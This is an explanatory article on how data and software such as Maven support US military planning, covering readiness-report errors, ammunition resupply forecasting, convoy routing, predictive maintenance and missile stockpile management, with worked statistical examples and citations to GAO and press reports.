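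A monthly report may be adequate for a rotation that lasts years, but it is far too slow for a 72-hour cycle. Maven, which updates continuously, would suit that cycle better once the Pentagon finishes adding readiness data to it.

The U.S. Marine Corps already collects some of these data in Maven. Its situation-report application, ODIN, became the official reporting tool on 7 July 2026. The Marine Corps says that units enter structured data instead of writing a narrative, and that the software combines their personnel, equipment and supply figures on one screen. Commanders had to activate their Maven licences to comply, according to DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps mandates use of new digital app for SITREPs* (2026).

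Structured entries are easy to add up and compare, but they can lose information that a narrative would have included. A commander might once have written that eight of ten trucks worked but that two of the eight could not manage a long road march. If the form has space only for the number of working trucks, the planner sees eight and does not learn about that limitation.

US Transportation Command began using Maven in 2025 to follow events in the areas it serves (Defense Daily, *Maven Makes Its Way Into U.S. Transportation Command*, 2025). DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027 to move beyond ‘fragmented’* (2026) reported that officials wrote in the 2027 budget request that funding for Maven and related software would replace "fragmented deployments" and set rigorous testing standards. Published accounts don't measure whether headquarters now send better-prepared units or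 move fewer units early.

### How bad reports mislead a planner

Readiness reports can be wrong without anyone lying. Some years ago, the Pentagon's inspector general audited ten Marine Corps aircraft squadrons and found that nine had misreported their readiness. Five gave the wrong number of aircraft able to fly their missions, generally one to three too many, and four misreported whether they had the right equipment. Defense Daily's *U.S. Marine Aviation Commanders Failing to Report Accurate Readiness Rates* explains that the Corps's guidance was unclear and commanders interpreted it differently. Commanders may also have reason to overstate readiness to look competent, or to understate it to get more spare parts. US rules give them some leeway to adjust their units' ratings.

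A solver makes overstated figures more harmful because it picks the units that look strongest. If ten squadrons each have eight working aircraft, but five report eight and five report ten, a solver looking for the five strongest will choose the ones that overstated, plan for 50 aircraft and get 40. Someone who picked five squadrons at random would, on average, expect 45 and get 40, which is half the solver's shortfall.

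Late reports can mislead planners about a unit's condition. During heavy fighting, aircraft break and people tire, so an old report usually makes a unit look better than it is. For a unit recovering at home, an old report may make it look worse. Delays can also lead planners to count people twice. Suppose two units have 850 soldiers each, and one lends the other 100 before a deployment. The borrower promptly reports 950, but until the lender updates its figure to 750, the planner sees 1,800 soldiers instead of 1,700. A database can catch this error only if it tracks named individuals rather than just unit totals.

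Broad ratings also lose information. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2003) found that the measures behind a single rating could vary by ten percentage points or more. If one rating covers staffing levels from 80% to 89%, two brigades that each need 4,000 people can have the same rating while one has 360 more people than the other. A planner should ask for the exact figures.

Even an exact figure may measure the wrong thing. In *Military Readiness*, GAO testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Maurer (2026) said that the Navy didn't track how many of a ship's assigned sailors were unavailable, for example because they were ill or on loan to another ship. GAO had also found the Navy's crewing data unreliable in April 2024, and the Navy hadn't fixed the problem by February 2026. Such data can make a ship look fully crewed when it isn't. In a GAO survey, 63% of ships' executive officers said that repairs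 at sea were at least moderately difficult with the sailors assigned to their ships.

Planners can make a similar mistake with aircraft by assuming they will meet the official availability target. The Air Force's C-130J transport met its target in only one of the ten years from 2015 to 2024, and the Army's CH-47F Chinook helicopter never did. Actual availability rates from recent months are a better basis for a plan.

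The simplest way to find a bad report is to compare it with records kept for another purpose, such as maintenance logs, flying hours or fuel use. If a squadron reports ten working jets but has flown only six of them in a month, the difference needs an explanation. The inspector general wanted the Marine Corps to use its maintenance system as the only source for aircraft readiness. Marine aviation leaders replied that combining it with a commander's assessment would be more accurate. Using both sources is better for catching errors, as long as the commander's figure isn't copied from the maintenance system.

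US reports rate a unit's resources (its people, equipment, supplies and training) separately from its ability to carry out its missions, and a gap between the two ratings is another warning. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2021) looked at 19 mission areas between 2017 and 2019. Resource ratings improved in ten of them, but mission ratings improved in only five, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Such a gap helps a planner decide which units to ask about, but it doesn't prove that either rating is wrong, since new equipment may take time to make a unit more capable.

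Planners can also check a random sample of units by phone or in person. If six of 30 units have overstated their readiness, a careful check of five has a 70% chance of finding at least one, and a check of ten has a 93% chance. The sample has to be random, because a planner who checks only the units that look weak will miss those that look strong on paper.

When there is time for only one or two calls to check figures, the solver can help the staff choose which to check. The staff changes one doubtful figure at a time and sees whether the recommendation changes. In the transport example, the 12-hour plan stays the best until B needs more than seven hours for job 1, so an error of an hour or two in that figure doesn't affect the choice. If a small change in one squadron's figure would lead the solver to send a different squadron, the planner should check that figure first. After the deployment,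 the staff should compare what each unit promised with what arrived. If a squadron has reported ten aircraft but sent only eight on three deployments in a row, the next plan should count on eight.

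## Keeping units supplied and equipment working

Wrong figures mislead both the planners who choose squadrons and the staff who send those squadrons shells, fuel and spare parts. Supply staff also have to forecast, because a convoy that leaves today carries what a unit will need in three days, and a mechanic who orders a gearbox only after the old one breaks may wait months for it. Software can improve forecasts of both supply needs and breakdowns, but it learns from past records, and war changes how fast units use up supplies and parts.

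### Ammunition resupply in four steps

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco chose ammunition resupply as a case study partly because Maven had succeeded in getting targets to artillery faster, which makes the artillery run out of shells faster. The staff has to forecast how much ammunition units will need, find out how much each unit has, order more and distribute it.

A program can forecast shell demand by starting from the target list in Maven, which includes targets that staff are still developing. If tomorrow's plan has 50 targets and each needs eight shells, the guns will need about 400, and probably more, because they will also fire at enemy guns that nobody could list in advance.

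The staff relies on units' status reports to learn what supplies they have on hand. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest connecting the Army's planned digital version of these reports to Maven, so that planners can see each battery's stock beside its planned targets. Software could then catch some errors. If a battery reported 2,000 shells yesterday, fired 400 and received none, it should have 1,600 today. A second report of 2,000 probably means that somebody copied the old figure. The orders to fire in Maven would give a rough check on how many shells the battery used.

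Incomplete reports are hard for logistics software to handle. If a battery leaves its ammunition count blank, a program that treats the blank as zero will send shells to a battery that may already have plenty, while a program that skips the battery may let it run out. A report that gives only a total can also hide a shortage of one component, such as the right fuzes. The best the software can do is estimate the missing figure, mark it as an estimate and show the staff whom to call.

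Before drafting the order, the program also has to count shells already in transit. A battery with 1,500 shells and another 1,200 on the way may need nothing, but a program that counts only the shells at the guns will order a second shipment. The order also depends on whether national stocks hold enough shells.

A distribution plan matches trucks and crews to deliveries. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software to draft one in minutes, and say a headquarters could use the time saved to react faster or compare more options. They also warn that officers may check the plan less if they assume the system has already cross-checked everything.

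### When to order more

An artillery battery should order shells before it runs low, because it keeps firing while the convoy is on its way. If it fires an average of 400 shells a day and delivery takes three days, it will use about 1,200 shells while it waits. But if it orders when it has exactly 1,200 left, it will run out before the convoy arrives about half the time.

The extra stock it needs depends on how much its daily use varies. Statisticians measure this with the standard deviation, which here is 120 shells. Over three days the standard deviation is 120 × √3, or about 208. It is less than three times 120 because busy and quiet days partly cancel out. To be about 95% sure of having enough, the battery adds 1.645 standard deviations to its average use:

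reorder point = 400 × 3 + 1.645 × 120 × √3 ≈ 1,542 shells

The battery would still run out before about one delivery in 20, or roughly once every two months if each delivery brings three days' supply. Raising the assurance to 99% takes only 142 more shells.

The formula assumes that each day's use is independent of the next day's. But battles last for days, so days of heavy use tend to come together. In the extreme case, where use is the same on all three days, the reorder point rises to 1,792.

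It also assumes that the staff knows the stock exactly. If the battery has overstated its stock by 300 shells, the staff will order when only 1,242 remain, and the chance that they last until the convoy arrives falls from 95% to 58%. If the report is instead one day old, the chance falls to about 40%, because the shells have to last four days rather than three. A planner who knows that reports arrive a day late can compensate by ordering at 1,995 shells.

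### When use suddenly doubles

If fighting doubles the battery's use to 800 shells a day, 1,542 shells last 1.9 days. The convoy arrives on the third day, so the guns have nothing to fire for about a day.

The 95% assurance applied only while use followed its old pattern. Under that pattern, the chance of firing 2,400 shells in three days is less than 1 in 100 million, but an offensive can use that many. More data from the quiet period wouldn't help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of average use in quiet periods, which doesn't apply during an offensive.

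Many forecasts also adapt slowly. After three days at the new rate, the battery has already run out of shells, but a 30-day average has risen only from 400 to 440 a day. A shorter average reacts sooner but rises after every random busy day.

A simple alarm works better for large changes. One that alerts staff whenever a battery fires more than 640 shells in a day will give a false alarm about once every 44 days while average use stays at the old rate. If average use jumps to 800, it has about a 90% chance of going off on the first day. A rise to 500 would set it off on only about one day in eight, but would show up more clearly in a weekly average.

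Even an alarm on the first day of heavy fighting may come too late. A battery that began that day with 3,200 shells would end it with three days' supply, just enough to last until a convoy arrived. A battery that began with only 1,542 would have needed to place its order more than a day before the fighting grew heavier.

That much warning has to come from plans and intelligence. If tomorrow's target list requires 800 shells and the forecast from past use is 400, the planner should go by the target list and order today. A staff preparing an offensive can raise the reorder point to about 3,080 if it expects both the average and the standard deviation to double. Planners get less notice of an enemy attack, so the forecast should also use intelligence reports. Software should show the forecasts from past use and from the plan side by side instead of averaging them.

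### Routing trucks under attack

Once the staff knows what to send, it has to match trucks to deliveries, which is a larger version of the assignment problem. Parcel companies' methods for this depend on knowing the state of every package, vehicle, warehouse and driver in near real time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge that UPS doesn't deliver off-road or under attack. The live route map they propose would therefore have to show where vehicles can travel and how likely they are to survive, and Army engineering centres are developing tools for this.

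When trucks may be attacked, the best route depends on risk as well as travel time, so someone has to tell the route-planning program how much delay is acceptable to prevent a loss. Suppose a truck can take a three-hour road with a 10% chance of being destroyed, or a five-hour road with a 2% chance. A program that minimises time will choose the first. The second takes two hours longer but avoids an average of 0.08 losses per trip, so it is better if the commander would accept more than 25 hours of delay to save one truck and its crew.

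A good route becomes more dangerous with use because the enemy notices it. Suppose the enemy can ambush one of two roads each day. An ambush would cost ten trucks on the northern road but only five on the southern road, which has more cover. A convoy that always goes south will lose five trucks per trip once the enemy learns the pattern. If it chooses its road at random and goes north a third of the time, it loses an average of 3.3 trucks per trip, whichever road the enemy ambushes. A standard routing program gives the same answer whenever it gets the same data, so someone has to add the randomness.

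Planners must also decide how many trucks to send. If a battery needs eight truckloads and each truck has an independent 10% chance of being lost, sending exactly eight gives only a 43% chance that they all arrive. Sending ten gives a 93% chance that at least eight do. But if the trucks travel together and one ambush can stop the whole convoy, the two spare trucks do not help. Splitting the load between two roads makes it much less likely that the battery receives nothing, but requires more escorts.

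A truck that stops transmitting may be destroyed or out of range, or its crew may have switched off the radio to avoid being found. If the software lists the truck as lost, it may send a second load that another battery needs. If it lists the truck as on schedule, the first battery may wait for shells that never arrive. Drivers therefore need to know before they leave which other road to take and when to turn back, because headquarters may not be able to send them a new plan.

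Stock figures go out of date. If a battery reported 2,000 shells two days ago and has used them at the normal rate since, it has about 1,200 left, which is below the reorder point of 1,542. A screen that still shows 2,000 makes the battery look safely stocked, so the screen should also show the age of the report and an estimate of the current stock.

Unpredictable delays on the road also raise the reorder point. If delivery still takes three days on average but varies with a standard deviation of one day, the battery must reorder when its stock falls to about 1,940 shells instead of 1,542. The extra stock is a target, so a commander may spread it over several sites, which creates more deliveries to plan.

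US forces have a lot of work to do on supply and repair in contested environments, even without new software. In June 2025, GAO issued a classified report on fuel supply with the public title "DOD is Not Prepared for a Contested Environment in the Indo-Pacific". GAO also found in January 2026 that Indo-Pacific Command and the services had not ensured that their exercises and wargames included repairing equipment in such an environment. A routing or repair tool that has worked only in exercises with open roads and working radios hasn't been tested under those conditions.

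### Logistics tools in use

Public sources on newer logistics tools mostly describe what the tools do and give few measured results. Transportation Command's time savings from the Iran war are unverified, and the figures for the Marine Corps' reporting tool in Maven are user numbers. The Air Force has ARTIV, an AI tool for planning complex airlifts, and Puckboard, which schedules crews. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list both but give no figures for the quality of the tools' plans.

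The Pentagon also has an AI tool called Monument, which identifies the shortages that do most to keep weapons out of service. Patrick Kelleher, the Pentagon official responsible for equipment readiness, described it to a panel in May 2026 (Luckenbaugh, 2026, *JUST IN*). He wants to be able to tell budget officials that buying five particular parts will raise a weapon's readiness by a given percentage within a given time. He said the Pentagon had struggled to explain what an extra dollar of maintenance buys, so maintenance lost out to other spending. A second tool, still in development, will look for suppliers of the parts.

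Monument's predictions would be easy to test. The Pentagon could record the predicted improvement before buying the parts and compare it with what happened, ideally using similar weapons that didn't get the parts as a baseline. Kelleher gave no such results. He said that the Pentagon has too few trained people to fit the parts, and that this can't be fixed quickly. If a workshop is short of mechanics, a forecast that assumes prompt repairs will overstate the improvement.

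### From a sensor to a new part

Mechanics can replace a part after it breaks, at a fixed interval, or when data suggest that it will soon fail, which is called predictive maintenance. On a fixed schedule, they might replace a truck tyre every 30,000 miles or three years, whatever its condition. A predictive system would use sensors and the records of similar tyres to estimate when that tyre will wear out. Mechanics can use all three approaches on the same vehicle. For example, it makes sense to let a cheap bulb fail before replacing it.

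On a helicopter, for example, sensors record how the gearbox vibrates in flight, because the vibration changes as a bearing wears. After landing, the crew copies the data to a computer. A program compares the readings with those from gearboxes that later failed, and alerts the maintenance crew if the estimated risk of failure passes a set threshold. A mechanic inspects the gearbox, orders a new one if necessary and fits it when the helicopter can be spared. A workshop then takes the old gearbox apart and reports whether it was failing.

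The data can be hard to collect and send. In its 2022 report on predictive maintenance, GAO found that Army units didn't have enough portable computers to collect data from vehicles and aircraft. Navy ships had limited bandwidth for sending data to analysts ashore, and the Navy had increased some sensor readings from one an hour to one a second.

A shortage of spare parts can also stop predictive maintenance. Military units normally hand in a worn part for repair and get a working one from the same pool. Under predictive maintenance, a unit wants the replacement while the old part is still in the aircraft, so the pool needs more spares. Buying them can take days to years. When GAO visited, the Air Force had no extra spares to support predictive maintenance on its KC-135 tankers.

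When a predictive maintenance alert leads a mechanic to replace a gearbox, the system's developers need someone to take the old gearbox apart and examine it, though this step is easy to skip. The gearbox can no longer fail in flight, so only an examination can show whether the alert was correct. A database that counts only failures would record every alert that prevented one as a false alarm.

Wartime use affects these models as it affects ammunition forecasts. If helicopters fly twice as many hours, a part with 60 days left at the old rate may last only 30. A model that measures wear in flying hours will handle this better than one that counts days, but either will have little data on damage from sand or combat if its records come from peacetime training.

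### When acting on the forecast pays

Of 1,000 parts, 20 will fail before the next scheduled check. A model flags 16 of these and 49 sound ones.

| | Will fail | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The model flags 80% of failing parts, but only about a quarter of the parts it flags are failing, because failures are rare.

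Replacing all 65 prevents 16 unplanned failures. If a planned replacement costs P and an unplanned failure costs F, this saves money when 16F is greater than 65P, so a failure must cost more than about four times as much as a planned replacement. The four failures the model misses happen either way, so they don't affect the comparison.

Replacing every flagged cabin light would waste money, but four times is a very low bar for a helicopter gearbox whose failure could kill the crew. The cost of a failure also depends on where it happens, because the service may have to fly a replacement part and a specialist to a remote base.

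Inspecting the 65 flagged parts before replacing any can change whether acting on the flags is worthwhile. If an inspection costs a tenth as much as a replacement and finds every failing part, the unit spends the equivalent of 6.5 replacements on inspections and then replaces 16 parts. Acting on the flags is then worthwhile if a failure costs more than about 1.4 times as much as a planned replacement. The inspections also leave 49 sound parts in place, which saves spares and avoids the risk of a mechanic damaging something during unnecessary work.

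More accurate alerts have a similar effect. GAO cites an airline's claim that over 95% of its maintenance alerts are valid. At that accuracy, replacing every flagged part saves money in almost every case where a failure costs more than a planned replacement.

Supply staff can use the forecast even if mechanics don't act on every flag. They can expect to need about 16 new parts for the 65 flagged aircraft or vehicles, and can move spares closer to those aircraft or vehicles. If they ordered 65, most would go unused. From past failures, they could have estimated that the fleet would need about 20, but not where they would be needed.

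### What GAO found in 2022, and what has changed

The Pentagon first told the services to adopt predictive maintenance in 2002. In 2022, GAO reported that they had made limited progress and did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts. Adoption was furthest along for aircraft, since some had carried suitable sensors for two decades, but some Army officials still considered the method somewhat experimental.

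The services did report successes. Sensors on an Apache helicopter detected a fault in a gearbox that might have failed within hours, and an Army commander said the warning may have saved two lives. The Navy and Marine Corps estimated that replacing faulty parts early had avoided 29 emergency landings. The Army said it had avoided $215 million in costs on its Black Hawk helicopters over six years.

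The Apache case is persuasive because the sensors found a specific fault. The totals are weaker evidence because they depend on estimates of what would have happened otherwise. Army aviation officials told GAO that they had no measure that could show predictive maintenance had caused readiness to improve.

The Marine Corps reported that 18 months of predictive maintenance had cut the downtime of its amphibious assault vehicles by 32%. In 2026, GAO told senators that the availability of these vehicles had risen more since 2015 than that of any other Marine vehicle it reviewed. Marine officials attributed that rise to units using the vehicles less as the Corps retired them. Lower use may also explain part of the earlier drop in downtime. Comparing vehicles with and without predictive maintenance, at similar mileage, would have helped to separate the two effects.

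In 2022, GAO made 16 recommendations on predictive maintenance to the military services, which had carried out nine by January 2026, according to GAO. Each service now has an office or group responsible for predictive maintenance, and all but the Marine Corps have a full plan for introducing it. Six of the seven unfinished recommendations concern measuring or monitoring the results.

The Navy has made the most progress. It has completed all four recommendations addressed to it, and since April 2025 its rules have required annual reporting of measures such as hours of unscheduled maintenance per flying hour. The Army expects to start its first formal predictive maintenance programmes in fiscal year 2027 and may not have its measures until then. The Air Force planned to finish its measures by December 2025 but had not sent GAO an update by January 2026. The Marine Corps last described its progress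 in November 2024, when it was still running pilot studies.

Better forecasts of failures could help keep US military equipment working, but they can't make up for a lack of spare parts or funding for overhauls. GAO testified in March 2026 that 25 of 27 Army and Air Force aircraft types had missed their availability goals in fiscal year 2024. Air Force depots often found corrosion or cracks only after an aircraft arrived, and then had to wait for parts and engineers' approval. Better predictions could let them order the parts in advance. But a lack of parts and materials was already the main reason 14 of 18 types of Army and Marine ground vehicle were out of service. The Army had also cut its major vehicle overhauls from 1,285 in 2015 to 12 in 2024.

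### Why maintainers ignore forecasts

The Navy first tested predictive maintenance at sea on the destroyer USS Mason. During the first trial, the crew did not act on the system's alerts, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. For a second trial on the same ship, the Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, who then acted on the alerts more often. GAO's account doesn't separate the effect of the corrections from the effect of the coaching. It also gives no accuracy figures for either trial, so the higher rate of action alone doesn't prove that the crew made better decisions.

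Officials from all four services told GAO that maintainers sometimes doubted the predictions. They were also short of time, and fixing something that still worked seemed less urgent than fixing something broken. At one site, maintainers complained that they had to record predictive work separately, which took time away from repairs.

A unit that reduces its maintenance hours could lose some of its mechanics, because the services base the number of maintainers partly on the hours they work. Officials feared that early reductions in hours would lead to staff cuts before units had cleared their backlogs, so the services introduced temporary exemptions.

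Maintainers are right to ignore a flag when acting on it would cost more than it saves. In the example of the 1,000 parts, if a failure costs twice as much as a planned replacement, replacing all 65 flagged parts costs as much as 65 planned replacements and saves the cost of only 32. Maintainers are also right to leave a flagged part in place if the only spare would have to come from another working aircraft, unless the part's failure would be dangerous. They should refuse to extend the interval for a safety-critical check until they have seen the analysis behind the change.

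When spares are short, inspecting flagged parts before replacing any can prevent more failures. With 20 spares for the 65 flagged parts, fitting the spares at random would prevent about five failures. Inspecting all 65 parts first could raise that to as many as 16.

Maintainers are wrong to ignore a flag just because the last three were false. When only a quarter of flags are correct, three in a row will all be false about 42% of the time, and the fourth may still point to a failing gearbox. Ignoring it is a form of algorithm aversion, the rejection of automated advice that people should have followed. A supervisor can reduce this by telling the crew in advance how many false alarms to expect and why the inspections are still worth the time.

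The software should also prompt crews for a brief reason whenever they reject an alert. If crews mostly answer "no spare", the supply staff need to fix the shortage, but if they mostly answer "inspected and sound", the developers need to improve the alerts.

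## Managing weapon stockpiles

A country that runs low on long-range missiles may wait years for its factories to replace them, whereas a convoy can usually resupply an artillery battery with shells within days. The people who manage a national stockpile must answer four questions. Software can help answer all four, but each also requires a judgement.

| Question | What software can add | What people still have to decide |
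|---|---|---|
| What is in stock, and where? | Compare records and flag those that disagree | Which record to trust until someone counts |
| How much should be in stock? | Estimate how much different wars would use | Which wars to prepare for |
| How should regions share it? | Find the split with the smallest expected shortage | How much a shortage in each region would matter |
| Does it still work? | Pick out the weapons most likely to have aged badly | How many failures are acceptable |

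### Counting what is there

The Pentagon keeps a shared database of munitions for all the services. GAO's *DOD Munitions*, published in November 2026, found that the Pentagon oversaw this database loosely and did not regularly reconcile it with the services' own figures. Officials therefore can't be sure the database shows what munitions would be available in a conflict, according to a Ukrainian account of the audit, Інше ТВ's *Пентагон за Ґегсета не здатний до комплексного планування і ефективного використання мільярдів* (2026). The Pentagon agreed to set regular dates for reconciling the figures, but only partly agreed to write a plan for managing the data.

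Interia's *Armia USA nie wie, ile ma amunicji. Miażdżący raport GAO* reports that GAO auditors checked 94 records of Army ammunition held at contractors' sites and found errors in 89. The Army didn't have accurate information on which contractor sites held its ammunition, and GAO's *DOD Financial Management* (2025) recommended a process for identifying them. Those sites hold only about 2% of the Army's ammunition by value, so the error rate may not apply to the rest. An error in a record doesn't mean that ammunition is missing, but the Army may send a truck to the wrong place because of it.

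Software can catch some of these errors by checking each count against deliveries and use. It can also count how many missiles a commander could use. Suppose the books show 2,000 missiles, but 150 are awaiting repair, 250 are committed to an ally's order and 100 are too far away to arrive in time. The remaining 1,500 would last 25 days if forces fired 60 a day, while the full 2,000 would last about 33.

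Accurate counts became more urgent during the 2026 war with Iran, when US forces used up large numbers of Patriot and THAAD interceptors, which shoot down ballistic missiles. *US military has used up nearly 80% of key missile interceptors* (Cohen, Sciutto and Britzky, 2026) cites two people familiar with the latest inventory report, who said that nearly 80% of the THAAD stock and about half of the Patriots were gone. CSIS estimates reported in Straight Arrow News' *US missile stocks shrink as Pentagon bets on cheaper weapons* put the losses at more than 38% for THAAD and about 64% for modern Patriots. The THAAD figures are compatible because CSIS gave only a minimum. The Patriot figures conflict, and outsiders can't tell which is right because the inventories are classified.

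These counts affect decisions about war. Cohen and colleagues report that military advisers raised the shortage before President Trump called off strikes on Iran in early August, although Gulf states' fear of retaliation also influenced him. The Pentagon said it had everything it needed.

### The tools that followed

The Pentagon's AI chief wants a 90-day picture of munitions. Published accounts describe several tools that could contribute to it, but do not report that the complete picture exists.

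At US Transportation Command, data specialists moved onto the operations floor and built prototypes in Maven, each within about a day of receiving a problem. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they made roughly 33 in two weeks. Some combined data on munitions use to anticipate demand, and about half of the 33 were still in use in the autumn, The Vanguard USA reports. Continued use suggests that staff found the tools convenient, but it doesn't show that the demand forecasts were accurate, and the command has published no figures on their accuracy.

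In September 2026, the Army awarded a Palantir subsidiary $48.1 million to replace nine separate ammunition systems with one. The new software is meant to track ammunition from planning and purchase through storage and testing to use or disposal. Military Times' *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management* (2026) says development will take 12 months. It also cites an Army journal article that criticised forecasts at lower levels for relying on assumptions and past trends instead of demand from actual training. Replacing nine systems with one should help changes in training schedules reach the people who order ammunition, but the forecasts will still be bad if units keep entering the same assumptions.

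### How long a stock lasts, and how long it takes to refill

Suppose a country has 2,000 missiles of one type, fires 60 a day and makes 50 a month. The stock lasts about 33 days (2,000 ÷ 60), and production during the war adds only one day. One week of firing uses 420 missiles, which take more than eight months to replace. Refilling the whole stock takes 40 months.

US forces fired about 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles at Iran from an estimated stock of 3,100, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Munitions Used vs. Iran Will Take Years to Replace*. Over the 39-day campaign, that averaged about 180 a week, nearly a year's output at the recent production rate of under 200 a year. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* projects that the stock will not return to its pre-war level until late 2030.

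US forces also fired more than 1,100 JASSM air-launched cruise missiles, but CSIS expects that stockpile to recover within several months to a year. The Air Force had been buying nearly 500 a year for a decade, so a large number were already on order. Tomahawk purchases, by comparison, had averaged 86 a year. The number of missiles fired therefore doesn't reliably indicate how long a shortage will last.

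The pre-war level can also be a misleading target. The Precision Strike Missile was so new that the Army had few before the war. Its stock can soon return to that level and still be far too small for a larger war.

In the worked example, a 90-day forecast depends mostly on the commander's plans. The factory will add 150 missiles in that time, but the commander may fire none or all 2,000. The screen should therefore show the assumed rate of fire beside the forecast and let planners change it.

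Ordering weapons requires a much longer forecast. CSIS expects the Pentagon to sign the contract for the JASSMs in its 2027 budget six months into that fiscal year. The first missile should arrive 36 months after signing, and the last 11 months after that. Buyers must therefore estimate what forces will need about three and a half to four and a half years after the fiscal year begins.

### Whether to spend or save

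A program that recommends how many missiles to fire needs an estimate of how long the war will last. The table gives the daily limit for the stock of 2,000 missiles, ignoring production.

| Assumed length of the war | Limit if the whole stock is available | Limit if 1,000 are kept for another war |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 100 a day | 50 a day |
| 30 days | 67 a day | 33 a day |
| 60 days | 33 a day | 17 a day |
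| 90 days | 22 a day | 11 a day |

If the commander wants to fire 60 weapons a day, the program should approve only if the war will last 20 or 30 days and no reserve is needed. Better stock data won't change that, because the answer depends on a guess about how long the war will last and a decision about how many weapons to keep for the next one.

Averaging estimates of a war's length can produce bad advice. Suppose a force has 2,000 missiles, and analysts see a 70% chance of a 20-day war and a 30% chance of a 60-day war. The average is 32 days. The stock would last that long at 62 missiles a day, so a program that plans for the average will allow 60. If the long war happens, the missiles run out with almost four weeks to go. A staff should look at each case separately. It may still choose to fire 60 a day for the first 20 days, provided the commander accepts that the remaining 800 missiles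 would allow only 20 a day for another 40 days.

The length of the war also depends on how many weapons a force uses early and how many it saves. Heavy strikes in the first week might end the war sooner, and a program that treats the war's length as fixed will miss that benefit. But commanders who expect every heavy strike to shorten the war will never save any weapons, so they need a specific reason to believe that a particular strike will do so.

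Saving missiles can mean accepting more risk or damage. Aircraft that use shorter-range weapons instead must fly closer to enemy defences. To save interceptors, US commanders let some Iranian projectiles fall on unpopulated parts of American bases, according to an NBC report cited by Straight Arrow News. Software can help by predicting where a projectile will land, but people must decide how much damage or risk to accept. Commanders made similar choices long before they had such software. *Ukraine, the US Defense Industrial Base*, a paper on the National Defense University's site, describes how the US Army rationed ammunition in Korea in 1952 until new production caught up.

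### How much to hold, and how to share it

US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in five weeks in Iran, and a war with China could involve ten times as many, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Budget Plan Seeks to Boost Munitions*. If one target in ten needed two long-range missiles, the strikes in Iran would have required 2,600 missiles and a war with China would require 26,000. Building the additional 23,400 at 50 a month would take 39 years, so a country that wants to be ready for the larger war has to expand its factories as well as its stockpile.

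A simulation can run each war thousands of times and show how many missiles would be enough in, say, 90% of the runs. It can also show whether money would be more useful spent on missiles or on spare factory capacity. It can't show how likely the war is in reality, or whether ships or hospitals would be a better use of the money. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* explains that after the Cold War, the defence industry organised itself for efficient peacetime production and regarded surge capacity as wasteful. The Pentagon also tends to put other purchases ahead of munitions in its budget.

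GAO found that the Pentagon has no overall plan linking production and funding to what its forces need. For example, the Army increased production of 155mm artillery shells because aid to allies had worsened shortages, not because of a calculation of the Pentagon's total needs. Without a plan, the department could also buy more of some weapons than it needs. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s Munitions Acceleration Council identifies 14 ‘critical’ weapons for 2027* (2026) reports that the council, set up in 2025, has chosen 14 weapons to focus on. El Español's *La guerra con Irán agrava el déficit de munición de EEUU* (2026) reports that the council still had no formal charter in late 2026. Software could divide a budget among the 14 weapons in seconds, but somebody would first have to decide how many of each the forces need.

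Sharing a stock of weapons between regions is an assignment problem with very uncertain demand. Suppose a command at war can use 1,000 more missiles, and the only ones available are in a region with a 5% chance of war before replacements arrive. A program that minimises the total expected shortage will move all 1,000, since the current war will certainly use them. If leaders think each missile short in the second war would do more than 20 times as much harm, and the program weights shortages accordingly, it will move none. That multiple is a political and military judgement, and a small change in it can reverse the recommendation.

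The United States faced this choice in 2026. Ari Cicurel of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told Jewish Insider that the Iran war had drawn long-range missiles from the Pacific (*As Iran war depletes U.S. missile stocks*, 2026). CSIS judged that the United States had enough munitions for any plausible course of the war but would be more vulnerable in a western Pacific conflict for several years. Allies are also waiting for weapons, including Japan, whose 400 Tomahawks may arrive late because the Pentagon is refilling its own stocks. According to *Munition Inventories* (Park, 2026), some inventories were in good shape by November and a few were critically short. A single figure for the whole stockpile would hide those shortages.

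### Testing whether stored weapons still work

Weapons age in storage as seals harden, batteries lose charge and propellant changes chemically. Stockpile surveillance means sampling and testing stored weapons to check whether they still work. Some tests, such as X-rays and electrical checks, leave the weapon intact, while a test firing uses it up.

If 59 randomly chosen missiles all work, testers can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the stock works. To see why, suppose that exactly 95% works. The chance that all 59 tests succeed is then

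0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048, or 4.8%

and it is lower still if the stock is worse. A stock that falls short of 95% would therefore pass less than one time in 20. With 58 tests, the chance would be 5.1%, slightly too high.

The stronger claim that at least 99% of the stock works requires 299 successes in a row. The zero-failure rule can also reject good stock, because a stock in which 98% of weapons work has a 70% chance of at least one failure in 59 tests. Allowing one failure while making the same 95% claim requires 93 tests. Testers should choose that number in advance, because the 95% confidence no longer holds if they add tests only after a failure.

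The Army had enough 155mm high-explosive shells for reliability and other tests from 2020 to 2023, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD’s Replenishment and Management of 155mm High Explosive Ammunition* (2024). But CSIS estimates that fewer than 278 THAAD interceptors are left, so a test programme of this size would fire about a fifth of them or more. Managers of such scarce weapons have to rely more on tests that leave the weapons intact.

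The sample must be random, and even then the overall average can be high when one depot is bad. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 missiles sit in a hot depot where 40% no longer work, and all the others work. Then 96% of the stock works, so the claim that at least 95% works is true. But about four in ten missiles will fail for a unit supplied from the hot depot.

### What a learned model of ageing can add

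A machine-learning model can search test results for links between failure and a weapon's age, manufacturer, production batch, temperature and travel history. It could then suggest which weapons to test first. If 5% of the stock is faulty, ten random tests have a 40% chance of finding a fault. If the model identifies batches in which 20% are faulty, ten tests of those batches have an 89% chance. Managers should still run the random tests alongside these targeted ones, because a sample of suspect weapons can't be used to estimate the failure rate of the whole stock.

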